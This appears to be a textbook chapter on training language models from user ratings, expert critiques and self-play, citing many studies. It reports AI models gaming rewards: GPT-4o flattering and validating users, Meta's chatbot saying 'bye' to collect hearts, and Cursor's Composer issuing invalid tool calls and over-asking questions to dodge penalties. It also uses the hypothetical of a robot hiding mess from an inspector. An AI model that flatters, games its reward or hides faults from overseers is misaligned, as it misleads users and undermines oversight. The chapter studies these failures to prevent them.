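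Rare answers make the method unstable. Suppose the old policy also showed an answer C with probability 0.001, and the new policy would show C half the time and B the other half. The likes for B contribute 0.4 to the estimate. One like for C has a weight of 0.5/0.001 = 500, so it adds 0.5. If C came up once in the log, the estimate is 0.4 or 0.9, depending on whether that user liked it. If C came up twice and both users liked it, the estimate is 1.4, which is impossible because the share of satisfied users can't exceed 1.

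Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, describe the usual fix, capping the weights. With a cap of 10, one like for C adds only 0.01, so the estimate is steadier but undervalues C if people do like it. Their own method also penalises a new policy when its estimate varies a lot, which favours policies that stay close to what the log covers. They also warn that if the log scores complaints as 1 and everything else as 0, a policy that never gives any logged answer has an estimated complaint rate of zero. The scores have to count satisfaction instead, so that such a policy has an estimated satisfaction of zero.

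Weighting cannot help with answers that the old policy never gave, which for text are almost all possible answers. The weights can also become very large for long answers, even when the two policies are similar. If the new policy makes each token of a 100-token answer 10% more likely, the weight for that answer is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. These problems are a strong reason to collect new ratings for the current model whenever possible.

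### Two experiments with real raters

In the late 2010s, researchers tested these ideas mainly on machine translation. Nguyen and colleagues trained a system on simulated human ratings, with noise modelled on real raters. Those raters might give anything from 20 to 80 points to a translation that averaged 50. The system learned about as well from the noisy ratings as from clean scores.

Real users' ratings were harder to learn from. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) used 148,000 star ratings of 69,412 product titles that eBay had translated from English into Spanish. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. Their starting model scored 28.4, and after training on the ratings it scored 28.2. Training on randomly shuffled ratings gave the same result.

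The users' ratings apparently had little to do with translation. Three bilingual experts re-rated 1,000 titles, and their average ratings did not correlate with the users'. One listing for bean seeds got one star from users and 4.7 from the experts. The team could not tell whether shoppers were rating the translation, the picture or the purchase. But the experts also barely agreed with each other, so part of the problem was that titles made of strings of keywords are hard to judge.

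The log was still useful without its ratings. Training on the old system's translations as if they were all correct raised the score to 34.5. The team then used searches that ended in a click and rewarded the model for including the words of the shopper's query in the translated title. That raised the share of query words in the titles from 63% to 68%, though BLEU hardly moved. Shoppers have more reason to be accurate when they search for a product and click on a result than when they give a star rating.

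For a follow-up paper, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) gave 800 translations of TED talks to university students who knew both languages. Sixteen students rated translations from one to five stars, and another fourteen picked the better of two. Agreement between raters was 0.23 with stars and 0.24 with pairs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters were about as consistent with each other when comparing two answers as when rating one, although comparing is often said to be easier.

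| Training signal | BLEU |
| --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 27.0 |
| The 800 star ratings, used directly | 27.5 |
| Reward model trained on pairs | 27.8 |
| Reward model trained on stars | 28.1 |
| Reward model trained on computed scores for the same translations | 28.2 |
| A computed score for every new translation | 32.5 |

Using a reward model doubled the gain because it could rate any number of new translations. The last two rows replace the students' ratings with scores computed from human reference translations. For the same 800 translations, perfectly consistent scores were only 0.1 points better than the students' ratings, so disagreement among raters limited the gain much less than the number of translations rated did. The reward model also relied on human input beyond the 800 ratings. To keep it from overfitting, the team also trained it on 90,000 other translations, scored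 against references that people had written earlier.

### Good or bad, without pairs

RLHF later made reward models standard, but they were usually trained on pairs of answers. DPO also needs pairs, and users rarely see two answers to the same request. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that trains on single answers marked good or bad. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

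For each answer, KTO computes r = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), the amount by which training has raised the answer's log-probability above that of a frozen copy of the model. It compares r with a reference point z, an estimate of how far the policy has drifted from the copy in general. The loss is

λ_good [1 − σ(β(r − z))] for an answer marked good

λ_bad [1 − σ(β(z − r))] for an answer marked bad

where β and σ play the same roles as in DPO and the two λs set how much each kind of mark counts. Making good answers more likely lowers the loss only if they gain more than the policy's general drift. An update that shifts probabilities indiscriminately raises z as well and achieves little, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the good answers.

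The curve σ is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. If β(r − z) is −5 for an answer marked good, that answer has about one thirty-eighth of the influence on training that it would have at 0. This limits the damage from mistaken marks, since a "good" on an answer the model now treats as very unlikely is often a mistake. But it can also make KTO less effective at training the model on examples that are correct but hard to learn.

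KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it still outperformed DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples and raised λ_good to compensate. In another test, they kept only one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. The KTO model beat the reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO, a difference within the margin of error.

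Ethayarajh and colleagues derived most of these marks from existing comparisons, labelling the preferred answer good and the rejected one bad. The experiments show that pairs are unnecessary, but they don't show that a user's casual rating is as informative as an annotator's considered choice. The flat part of the curve also doesn't protect against errors that many users share. If people tend to approve of flattery, for example, flattering answers won't look like outliers.

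### When users become the raters

OpenAI met this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

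That was an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the thumbs data, so it is uncertain how much that data contributed to the problem. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought including such data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

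The review before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But those trials measured thumbs ratings, among other things, and a model trained to get approval was likely to do well on them. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no formal test for sycophancy. It released the update because the measured results were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

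Meta ran the kind of experiment that the OpenAI case lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so by the formula above each message carries about 0.01 bits. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

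| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 more hearts per million messages, and the model became considerably less helpful. It also became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions, and began to end conversations for no reason. Users often give a heart as they sign off, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The reward model learned this association, and the policy over-optimized the reward model by exploiting it, in one case saying goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. The reward model also gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom give them hearts, and Meta relied on a separate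 safety reward to counteract that.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on users' behaviour rather than their explicit ratings. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company updates the model as often as every five hours. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, and tests it for regressions before release. Because updates are so frequent, the rewards are for answers from the model being trained or a nearly identical version, which avoids most of the problems of learning from old logs. The rewards are still noisy, so training needs very large batches.

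In live comparisons, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor gave no margins of error. Whether an edit stays in the code is probably a better signal than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, since bad code causes problems for the user who keeps it.

Composer still learned to exploit loopholes in its training. The model has to issue a tool call in a valid format to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid calls, and Composer began to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. This probably happened because failed attempts become less likely under the update rule while discarded ones have no effect, so probability shifts from attempts with valid calls to attempts with invalid ones. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls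 as failures.

The other loophole was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit. Such questions are often useful, but the reward never penalized asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch than a benchmark does, because people trying to get work done won't tolerate it. That is plausible for broken tool calls, but it applies less well to flattery, which many users of GPT-4o enjoyed.

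### What users write next

Users correct chatbots far more often than they praise them. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. 1.25% of user messages expressed satisfaction, while 26.5% asked for another attempt and gave some indication of what to change. Such a request contains far more information than a thumbs-down.

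The method has the model rewrite an unsatisfactory answer using the user's comment, then trains the model with DPO to prefer the rewrite. In a test on mathematics, where simulated users only pointed to the faulty step, average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The comments came from a dataset in which people had marked the errors step by step, so the feedback was expert labelling presented as conversation. With ordinary conversations, the researchers found it essential to filter out low-quality data.

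Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the follow-up message to work out which words of an answer were at fault. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains about the extra words. The training program shows the model the complaint and recomputes the probability of each token in the original answer. For token i, the update uses

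Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | prompt, complaint, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | prompt, earlier tokens) ]

in place of a single score for the whole answer. Tokens that look worse in hindsight, here the ones after "YES", become less likely. This addresses the old problem of spreading one rating evenly over every word, and it needs no reward model. After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, improved slightly on all the benchmarks tested. The 4-billion version improved more on a general chat benchmark, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but got a little worse at hard mathematics and coding prompts.

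These methods still depend on users knowing whether an answer was good. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens over many rounds when users don't know, or are too polite to say. Small models did simulated tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge accepted. One judge was a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction. An early version counted polite thanks as success, and three of its five runs on a shopping benchmark collapsed after the first night's training. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to runs trained on true outcomes, but by day 60 they had fallen to the level of models that judged themselves, apparently because clear verdicts were too scarce. Across 97 two-week runs, the share of failures among accepted attempts strongly predicted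 how badly a run ended.

On a customer-service benchmark, 80% of the attempts that the later judge accepted were failures. The judge had read the simulated customers' reactions correctly, since they had thanked the agent. But the customers could see only the conversation, not the database that recorded whether the agent had done what they asked.

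## How can a few expensive judgements guide a whole training run?

Anyone who checked the database could have seen which of those customers got what they asked for. But checking takes much longer than reading a thank-you message, and a training run may include a million conversations. A developer could instead have someone check a few hundred and use the results to learn when a customer's thanks are good evidence of success.

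### Reward on a few episodes

Paul Christiano described this approach, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in a May 2016 essay. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy gets a reward after every episode (one attempt at its task). In the semi-supervised version, it gets a reward after only a small share of episodes, but its performance on all of them still counts. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) centred their proposals for supervising AI with limited human time on this approach. The episodes that get a reward are either chosen at random or requested by the learning program, which selects the ones it expects to learn most from.

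Christiano measured the resources used by a training run as N + 1000F, where N is the number of episodes and F is the number of judgements, so one judgement counts as much as a thousand episodes. A run of a million episodes with 1,000 judged comes to 2 million. Judging them all would bring the total to 1.001 billion, about 500 times as much. The simplest algorithm would ignore the 999,000 unjudged episodes and learn very slowly from the rest. The aim is to learn almost as fast as if every episode had been judged.

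The main attraction for alignment is that fewer judgements can each be made more carefully. A reviewer with 1,000 hours can give each of a million episodes 3.6 seconds, or each of 1,000 episodes an hour. An hour is long enough to run the code, look up the sources or consult a colleague. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by contrast, are very numerous, but each involves very little thought.

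The approach also changes the role of easily measured signals. Amodei and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans an office. The real reward is the verdict of a person who inspects the office in detail, and an easier substitute is whether any dirt is visible. If the developer defines the reward as the absence of visible dirt, a robot that sweeps the mess under the rug gets the full reward. In semi-supervised learning, visible dirt is only evidence about the inspector's verdict. Once an inspector lifts the rug and gives a low score, the program can learn that a clean-looking floor next to a lumpy rug is not a reliable sign of a clean office. Amodei and colleagues thought this might even encourage a system to be transparent, since hiding a mess makes its own easily measured feedback less useful.

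This works only if some inspection finds the problem. Suppose the robot hides a mess in one episode out of 10,000. A million episodes would include about 100 hidden messes, but if 1,000 episodes are chosen at random for labelling, there is a 90% chance that none of them contains one. Judging those 1,000 episodes more carefully would not reveal the fault.

In Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, Christiano gives another reason to reduce the amount of human feedback needed for training. Several of the methods he favoured for controlling AI need a lot of human interaction, and reducing it would make them more practical relative to methods that need less. He also notes that ratings, unlike labelled photographs, are hard to reuse for another model, because they apply to the answers one particular model gave.

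### Spreading a judgement over many outputs

Amodei and colleagues listed several ways to use the unlabelled episodes. For example, a program can use them to learn how its environment behaves, which requires no rewards. Another option, which became standard, was to train a reward model on the labelled episodes and use it to estimate the rewards for the rest.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed that this could work for fairly complex tasks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the clip that showed better behaviour, usually within three to five seconds. The reward model gave a number to every moment of a clip. The formula for RLHF given earlier, known as the Bradley-Terry model, then turned the difference between the two clips' totals into the probability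 that a contractor would prefer one clip to the other.

For each comparison, the loss is −log of the probability the model gave to the clip that the person chose. If the totals are 3 for clip A and 1 for clip B, the model gives A a probability of 0.88. The loss is then 0.13 if the person picks A and 2.13 if the person picks B. When the person picks B, training moves the totals closer together or reverses their order.

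People sometimes press the wrong button, even when the difference is obvious. The researchers therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random, which changes a predicted probability P to 0.9P + 0.05. For a wrong answer on a pair whose totals differ by 10, this correction reduces the loss from 10 to about 3, so a single mistake distorts the reward model much less.

If people keep preferring upright robots in comparisons, the reward model will give higher rewards to upright robots in millions of moments that nobody watches. This generalisation reduces the number of human judgements needed, but it also causes the reward model's errors.

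On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games with 5,500 comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, the policy outperformed one trained on the game's own score with a similar algorithm, because the contractors rewarded any progress toward overtaking another car. In Qbert, the policy never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward function, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

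People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the policies did. The results with human feedback came from a single run per task, but the method has since worked well outside games. Developers applied it to language models, where it is known as RLHF, and used it to train ChatGPT.

### Over-optimization

A reward model fitted to a few hundred comparisons will be wrong about many outputs, and reinforcement learning favours the outputs that the reward model overrates. Suppose 1,000 stories all deserve 50 points out of 100, and the reward model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The top-scoring story will get about 66 points, and the extra 16 will be entirely due to error. Training would make that story more likely even though it is no better than the others.

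If the errors followed no pattern, this would waste effort without doing much harm. But a reward model might, for example, consistently overrate long stories. The policy can then learn to write stories longer than any in the reward model's training data, and eventually the stories get worse. Over-optimization means continuing to train after the true quality has started to fall, while the reward model's score keeps rising. Meta's chatbot was over-optimized in this way when it learned to say "bye" to get hearts.

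Christiano and colleagues found an early example in Pong, a simple tennis game. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so its rallies were almost endless. The early clips showed unskilled play, so the reward model probably learned a lot about missing the ball and little about winning. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the policy changes.

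### Stop, ask the expert, refit

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, built a training procedure around that conclusion for work that a few experts can judge well but only slowly. Their reward model is a language model that writes a critique before it gives a score. They call it a proxy because it stands in for the expert. In the more successful version of the procedure, the proxy learns by fine-tuning.

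1. The policy writes a first batch of outputs. The expert writes a detailed critique of each one and scores it out of 100, and the researchers fine-tune the proxy to produce the same critiques and scores.
2. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on the proxy's scores for a few hundred steps.
3. Training stops, and the expert critiques a fresh batch from the current policy.
4. The researchers fine-tune the proxy on the new critiques, and training resumes.

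The other version leaves the proxy's network unchanged and puts the expert's guidance in its prompt, as either a grading rubric or a few graded examples. These proxies are easier to exploit, so the researchers asked the expert to score 100 new outputs every 50 steps and refitted the proxy once the scores fell significantly. Waiting longer was risky because over-optimization proved hard to reverse.

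Ye and Benton tried both versions on two tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for alignment research and planned the best first experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. In both tasks, the proxy was a copy of the policy's original model.

They reported results as performance gap recovered (PGR), a measure borrowed from research on weak models supervising stronger ones.

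PGR = (result − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

If a model scores 60 before training, 72 after training with limited supervision and 80 with full supervision, the limited-supervision method has a PGR of (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6. Ye and Benton set the ceiling by having the expert score every training output, on the order of 100,000 in total. That raised the average score the expert gave by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They ended those runs by hand when the outputs became too alike, so the ceiling depends partly on their judgement of when to stop.

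| Policy | How the proxy learned from the expert | Reduction in expert judgements | Gap recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B (stories) | It did not | – | 8% |
| | Rubric or examples in the prompt | 50 times | up to 35% |
| | Fine-tuning, small batches | up to 20 times | about 80% |
| | Fine-tuning, large batches | 3 times | 100% |
| Haiku 4.5 (research plans) | It did not | – | 39% |
| | Rubric in the prompt | 30 times | about 35% |
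| | Fine-tuning | 10 times | 100% |

In the rows where the proxy did not learn from the expert, it graded with its original abilities, and the expert only decided when to stop. For Haiku 4.5, this worked slightly better than the rubric method. So the 30-fold saving is only relative to full supervision, and the expert's guidance added nothing. The fine-tuning results are much stronger. For stories, fine-tuning closed 80% of the gap, or about 31 points on the expert's scale, compared with about 3 for the proxy alone.

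Even the small batches would take a human expert a long time. The first had 3,000 critiques and each later one had 1,500, for a total of roughly 7,500, which is 20 times fewer than full supervision would need. At ten minutes per critique, one expert would need 1,250 hours, or about 31 full-time weeks, compared with about 12 years for full supervision. A company could afford 7,500 expert critiques for an important skill, but not for every skill it wants a model to have.

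Fewer critiques would not have been enough for this method. On stories, fine-tuning on a small number made the proxy agree with the expert less than before, and agreement improved only with more data. The rubric method needed only ten graded stories to write a rubric, but the rubrics varied so much in quality that the researchers generated 20 at a time and kept the three that agreed best with the expert on 800 other graded samples. Most of that method's budget went on choosing between proxies and checking for over-optimization.

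Ye and Benton also retrained the story-writing policy from scratch with the proxies saved from different rounds. Proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap. The proxy from the first round, which had learned only from the untrained policy's stories, did not. This fits the Pong result, where judgements of a beginner's play were also a poor guide to better play.

### When does a proxy stop being useful?

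A proxy can help without giving the same scores as the expert. Training compares outputs written for the same prompt, so what counts is the advantage, an output's score minus the average for that prompt. Ye and Benton derive a simple approximation. If one step of training changes each output's probability in proportion to its proxy advantage, then

change in the expert's average score ≈ η × average of (expert score × proxy advantage)

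where η is the size of the step. Suppose the expert gives four stories 40, 50, 60 and 70 points, and the proxy gives them 50, 40, 60 and 70. The proxy's average is 55, so its advantages are −5, −15, 5 and 15. The products are −200, −750, 300 and 1,050, which average 100. Because this is positive, training on the proxy should raise the expert's score even though the proxy has the two worst stories the wrong way round.

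The correlation between the two sets of advantages, 0.8 in this example, roughly measures a proxy's quality. Among proxies made in the same way, those with higher correlations usually led to better policies. But the correlation fell as training went on, and it fell fastest for the proxies that were easiest to exploit. A precise measurement takes on the order of a thousand expert judgements.

The approximation was too optimistic, usually predicting an improvement even when the expert's scores were falling. Ye and Benton suggest that quality improves gradually but can collapse suddenly, when a policy becomes incoherent or its outputs get far too long. A developer therefore still needs the later checks, even if the correlation is good at the start.

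### Comments and scores

The experts' written critiques mattered more than their scores. In one test on stories, Ye and Benton trained a proxy to predict only the score, using as many judgements as in the large-batch runs. The policy over-optimized against it within 200 steps, and did so again after every refit. In another test, a proxy given the critiques without the scores did as well as one trained on both, recovering about 80% of the gap with small batches.

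One explanation is that the same score can be given for many reasons. If a story gets 45, the score doesn't show whether the problem was the clichés, the plot or the length, so the proxy may rely on whichever feature happens to go with low scores in the batch. A critique identifies the fault, which makes the proxy more likely to detect it in a different story.

However, the comparison does not isolate that explanation. The score-only proxy produced a number directly, while the others wrote a critique before scoring, so some of their robustness may come from reasoning about each story first. Testing a score-only proxy that also reasoned in writing would help separate the two effects. Either way, the result is useful to developers paying for expert time, because an expert who has read a story closely enough to score it can explain the score at little extra cost.

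### Choosing what to label

Active learning reserves expensive judgements for the most informative cases, since it seems wasteful to judge outputs that the reward model can already score accurately. It might also catch rare faults that random sampling misses, such as the mess under the rug. So far, it has improved this kind of training surprisingly little.

Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks this was worse than choosing pairs at random. They wanted to choose pairs by how useful each answer was expected to be, and called disagreement a crude approximation to that. Reward models may disagree most about strange clips that have little to do with good performance.

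Ye and Benton tried two selection rules. The first picked outputs to which the proxy gave very different scores when it graded them ten times. The second picked outputs on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most. This saves no expert time, because the expert has to grade every candidate first. Neither rule produced a better proxy than random choice. Two prompts written from the same examples differed more in quality than the selection rules did on average. They tested the rules only for prompts, which have room for five to ten examples, and chose those examples from about 100 candidates. Selection might still help with fine-tuning, which uses thousands of examples.

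Careful selection works well in testing. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that about ten well-chosen questions could replace several entire safety benchmarks, cutting the cost of evaluation by 97% to 99%. They had answers from 192 language models, so they could work out beforehand which questions separate safer models from less safe ones. There is no such record in training, because the policy keeps producing outputs that nobody has judged.

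Selecting by uncertainty also creates a safety risk, because it misses errors that the reward model makes with confidence. If the model confidently rates an office as clean whenever the floor looks clean, this method will never prompt a human to check for dirt under the rug. Some random checks are therefore still necessary.

### When the expert is a model

The main limitation of Ye and Benton's experiments is that the expert was a language model. Ye and Benton chose experts much stronger than the policies, to imitate the gap between human experts and the models they train. But human experts get tired and disagree with one another, while Claude Opus is always available and reasonably consistent, with repeated scores for the same story varying by only 4 to 5 points. For the research plans, the expert and proxy came from the same family of models, which may have made the expert's judgement easier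 to learn. The study also covered only two tasks, with one or two runs per method.

A developer might hope to use a model in place of a human expert, at least for judging research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how well models' judgements of AI safety research match those of experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers rated them. Each researcher first worked alone, then discussed disagreements with a partner and revised the ratings. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' ratings agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time.

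The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Every other model scored within the range expected from guessing, including Opus 4.5, which served as the expert on research plans in Ye and Benton's experiments. This weakens the case for treating a high score from Opus 4.5 as a sign of good research. It does not show that Opus 4.5 graded the plans badly, because judging a plan for one experiment is a different task from comparing proposals. With only 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the benchmark can't rule out that some of these models have modest skill.

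Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Examples of researchers' preferences helped some models and not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to look for shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

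Two models released after Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not do reliably better than guessing. A reader of the post about *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the comparison was unfair to both sides, since the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models wrote little and could not search the web. More effort did help Fable 5, which scored 48% on its lowest effort setting and 60% on its highest. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to good research.

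The researchers agreed with each other on 53% of comparisons when working alone, barely more than chance, and on 49% after discussion. Agreement reached 68% only for the 65 of 353 comparisons that they had discussed and were strongly confident about. Ye and Benton got their tenfold saving on research plans without discarding any of the expert's judgements. But a developer who hired human researchers and kept only their most reliable judgements might have to collect about five for each one used, which would cancel at least half of that saving.

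## How does self-play work in games and in language models?

The rules of backgammon determine who won, however strong the players are, so no expert has to judge the result. A program can therefore play millions of games against itself and get the correct result for every one.

Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon learned backgammon through self-play in the early 1990s and came close to the level of the best human players. Go took much longer. Chess programs judged positions with rules of thumb from human experts, but nobody found any that worked for Go, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned from a database of games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, reached a superhuman level through self-play alone.

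Self-play also gives a program an opponent of the right strength. A beginner who plays only against a champion loses every game, so the beginner can't learn from the results which moves were better. Against a copy of itself, a program wins about half the games that aren't drawn. Each result is then most informative, just as a yes/no rating is when both answers are equally likely. The opponent also improves as the program does.

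### AlphaZero's loop

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method from Go to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Its program, AlphaZero, combines a neural network with a search procedure. For any position, the network gives each move a probability and estimates the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network starts with random settings, so its first games are nearly random.

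1. Search. Before each move, the program simulates many continuations. It prefers moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good positions, and that it has not yet examined much. How often the search visits each move determines a second set of move probabilities, π.
2. Play. The program draws a move from π, for both sides, until the game ends.
3. Score. The rules give the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
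4. Update. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large network weights. The updated network then plays the next games.

Suppose the network sets v to 0.5 and gives three possible moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The search changes these probabilities to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the program wins the game. The first part of the loss is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. The second part is 1.19, and it would fall to 0.64 if the network's probabilities matched those of the search. Training therefore raises both v for this position and the probability of the second move.

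The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone because it looks ahead. By imitating the search, the network learns to immediately pick moves that previously took many simulations to find. The next search starts from this improved network and finds even better moves. The results of real games keep the estimates v tied to which positions actually lead to wins.

AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions, while 5,000 specialised chips generated the games. It overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match it won 28 games and drew 72, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It also rediscovered the twelve most common human chess openings. Silver and colleagues supplied the rules, a way to encode the board, and the design of the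 network and search, but no human games.

### What language tasks lack

For most requests to a language model, no rule determines whether an answer is good. Debate is one attempt to address this, in which two copies of a model argue and a judge picks the winner.

Language tasks also lack a natural opponent. Two copies of a model that answer the same question are not usefully competing. If one copy (the proposer) sets questions for the other (the solver), the questions may be too easy, too hard or meaningless. A proposer that is rewarded whenever the solver fails could earn that reward by writing nonsense.

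Search is also harder to reproduce in language models. A model drafting a letter cannot compute how the reader will respond, the way a chess program can compute the position that follows each move. A typical chess position also has only a few dozen legal moves. Text allows so many more choices that random output would almost never earn a reward, which is why nearly all language-model self-play starts from a pretrained model.

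For language models, researchers have replaced the rules of the game with existing answers, a program that runs code, a majority vote or a model's own score. These substitutes vary greatly in reliability.

### Existing answers

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which starts from a model already trained on demonstrations. In each round, the current model answers prompts from the demonstration set, and a new version learns to tell the demonstration answers from the current model's. The training uses the DPO loss given earlier, with the demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own as the rejected one. Nobody has to compare the answers, because the method assumes that the demonstration is better.

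One prompt is a question about how commuters in Southampton usually travel. The demonstration answer includes a caveat about having no current data and lists buses as historically the most popular choice. The model's earlier answer was that 55% of commuters use cars. Training makes answers like the demonstration more likely relative to answers like the model's earlier one.

Chen and colleagues applied SPIN to a 7-billion-parameter model called Zephyr, using 50,000 demonstrations. Its average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of standard tests, rose from 58.14 to 63.16. Further ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations left its scores flat or lowered them. SPIN did about as well as DPO, which used 62,000 additional comparisons. The paper describes the demonstrations as human, but they came from UltraChat, a collection of conversations written by ChatGPT, so human labels again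 entered indirectly, through ChatGPT.

SPIN can train a model to match its demonstrations but not to surpass them. Once the model's answers are the same as the demonstrations, the two terms in the DPO loss are equal, and the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69, whatever the policy does.

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) showed that training can become unstable near this point, because the loss becomes the same for every policy. Their version, T-SPIN, adds a comparison between the model's current answers and those it gave before the first round. These still differ after the current answers have come to match the demonstrations. With a quarter of the demonstrations, T-SPIN matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on the full set. The extra comparison makes training steadier, but it gives no information about what would be better than a demonstration.

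### A program that runs code

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) wanted a model to set its own tasks and get reliable rewards for solving them. They chose programming because running a program shows what it does. The same model proposes and solves the tasks, each of which involves a program, an input and the resulting output.

For example, a program might sort a list of numbers and return the second smallest. Each kind of task hides a different part of the triplet of program, input and output.

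- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input [7, 2, 5] and has to predict the output, which is 5.
- In abduction, the solver sees the program and the output 5 and has to find an input that produces it. The input [1, 9, 5] is as good as the original, so the checker runs the program on the solver's input and looks only at the output.
- In induction, the solver sees a short description and half of a set of inputs and outputs, and has to write the program. The checker tests it on the whole set, including the hidden half, which prevents the solver from passing with a list of memorised cases.

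For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input. The system then runs the program in Python to get the output, so the correct answer doesn't depend on the model's prediction. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky software packages, or give different outputs when run twice. It stores valid tasks and later shows some to the proposer, with an instruction to write something different. People supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and the method can start without it.

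The solver makes several attempts at each task. If s is the share that succeed, the main rewards are

solver: 1 for a correct answer, 0 otherwise

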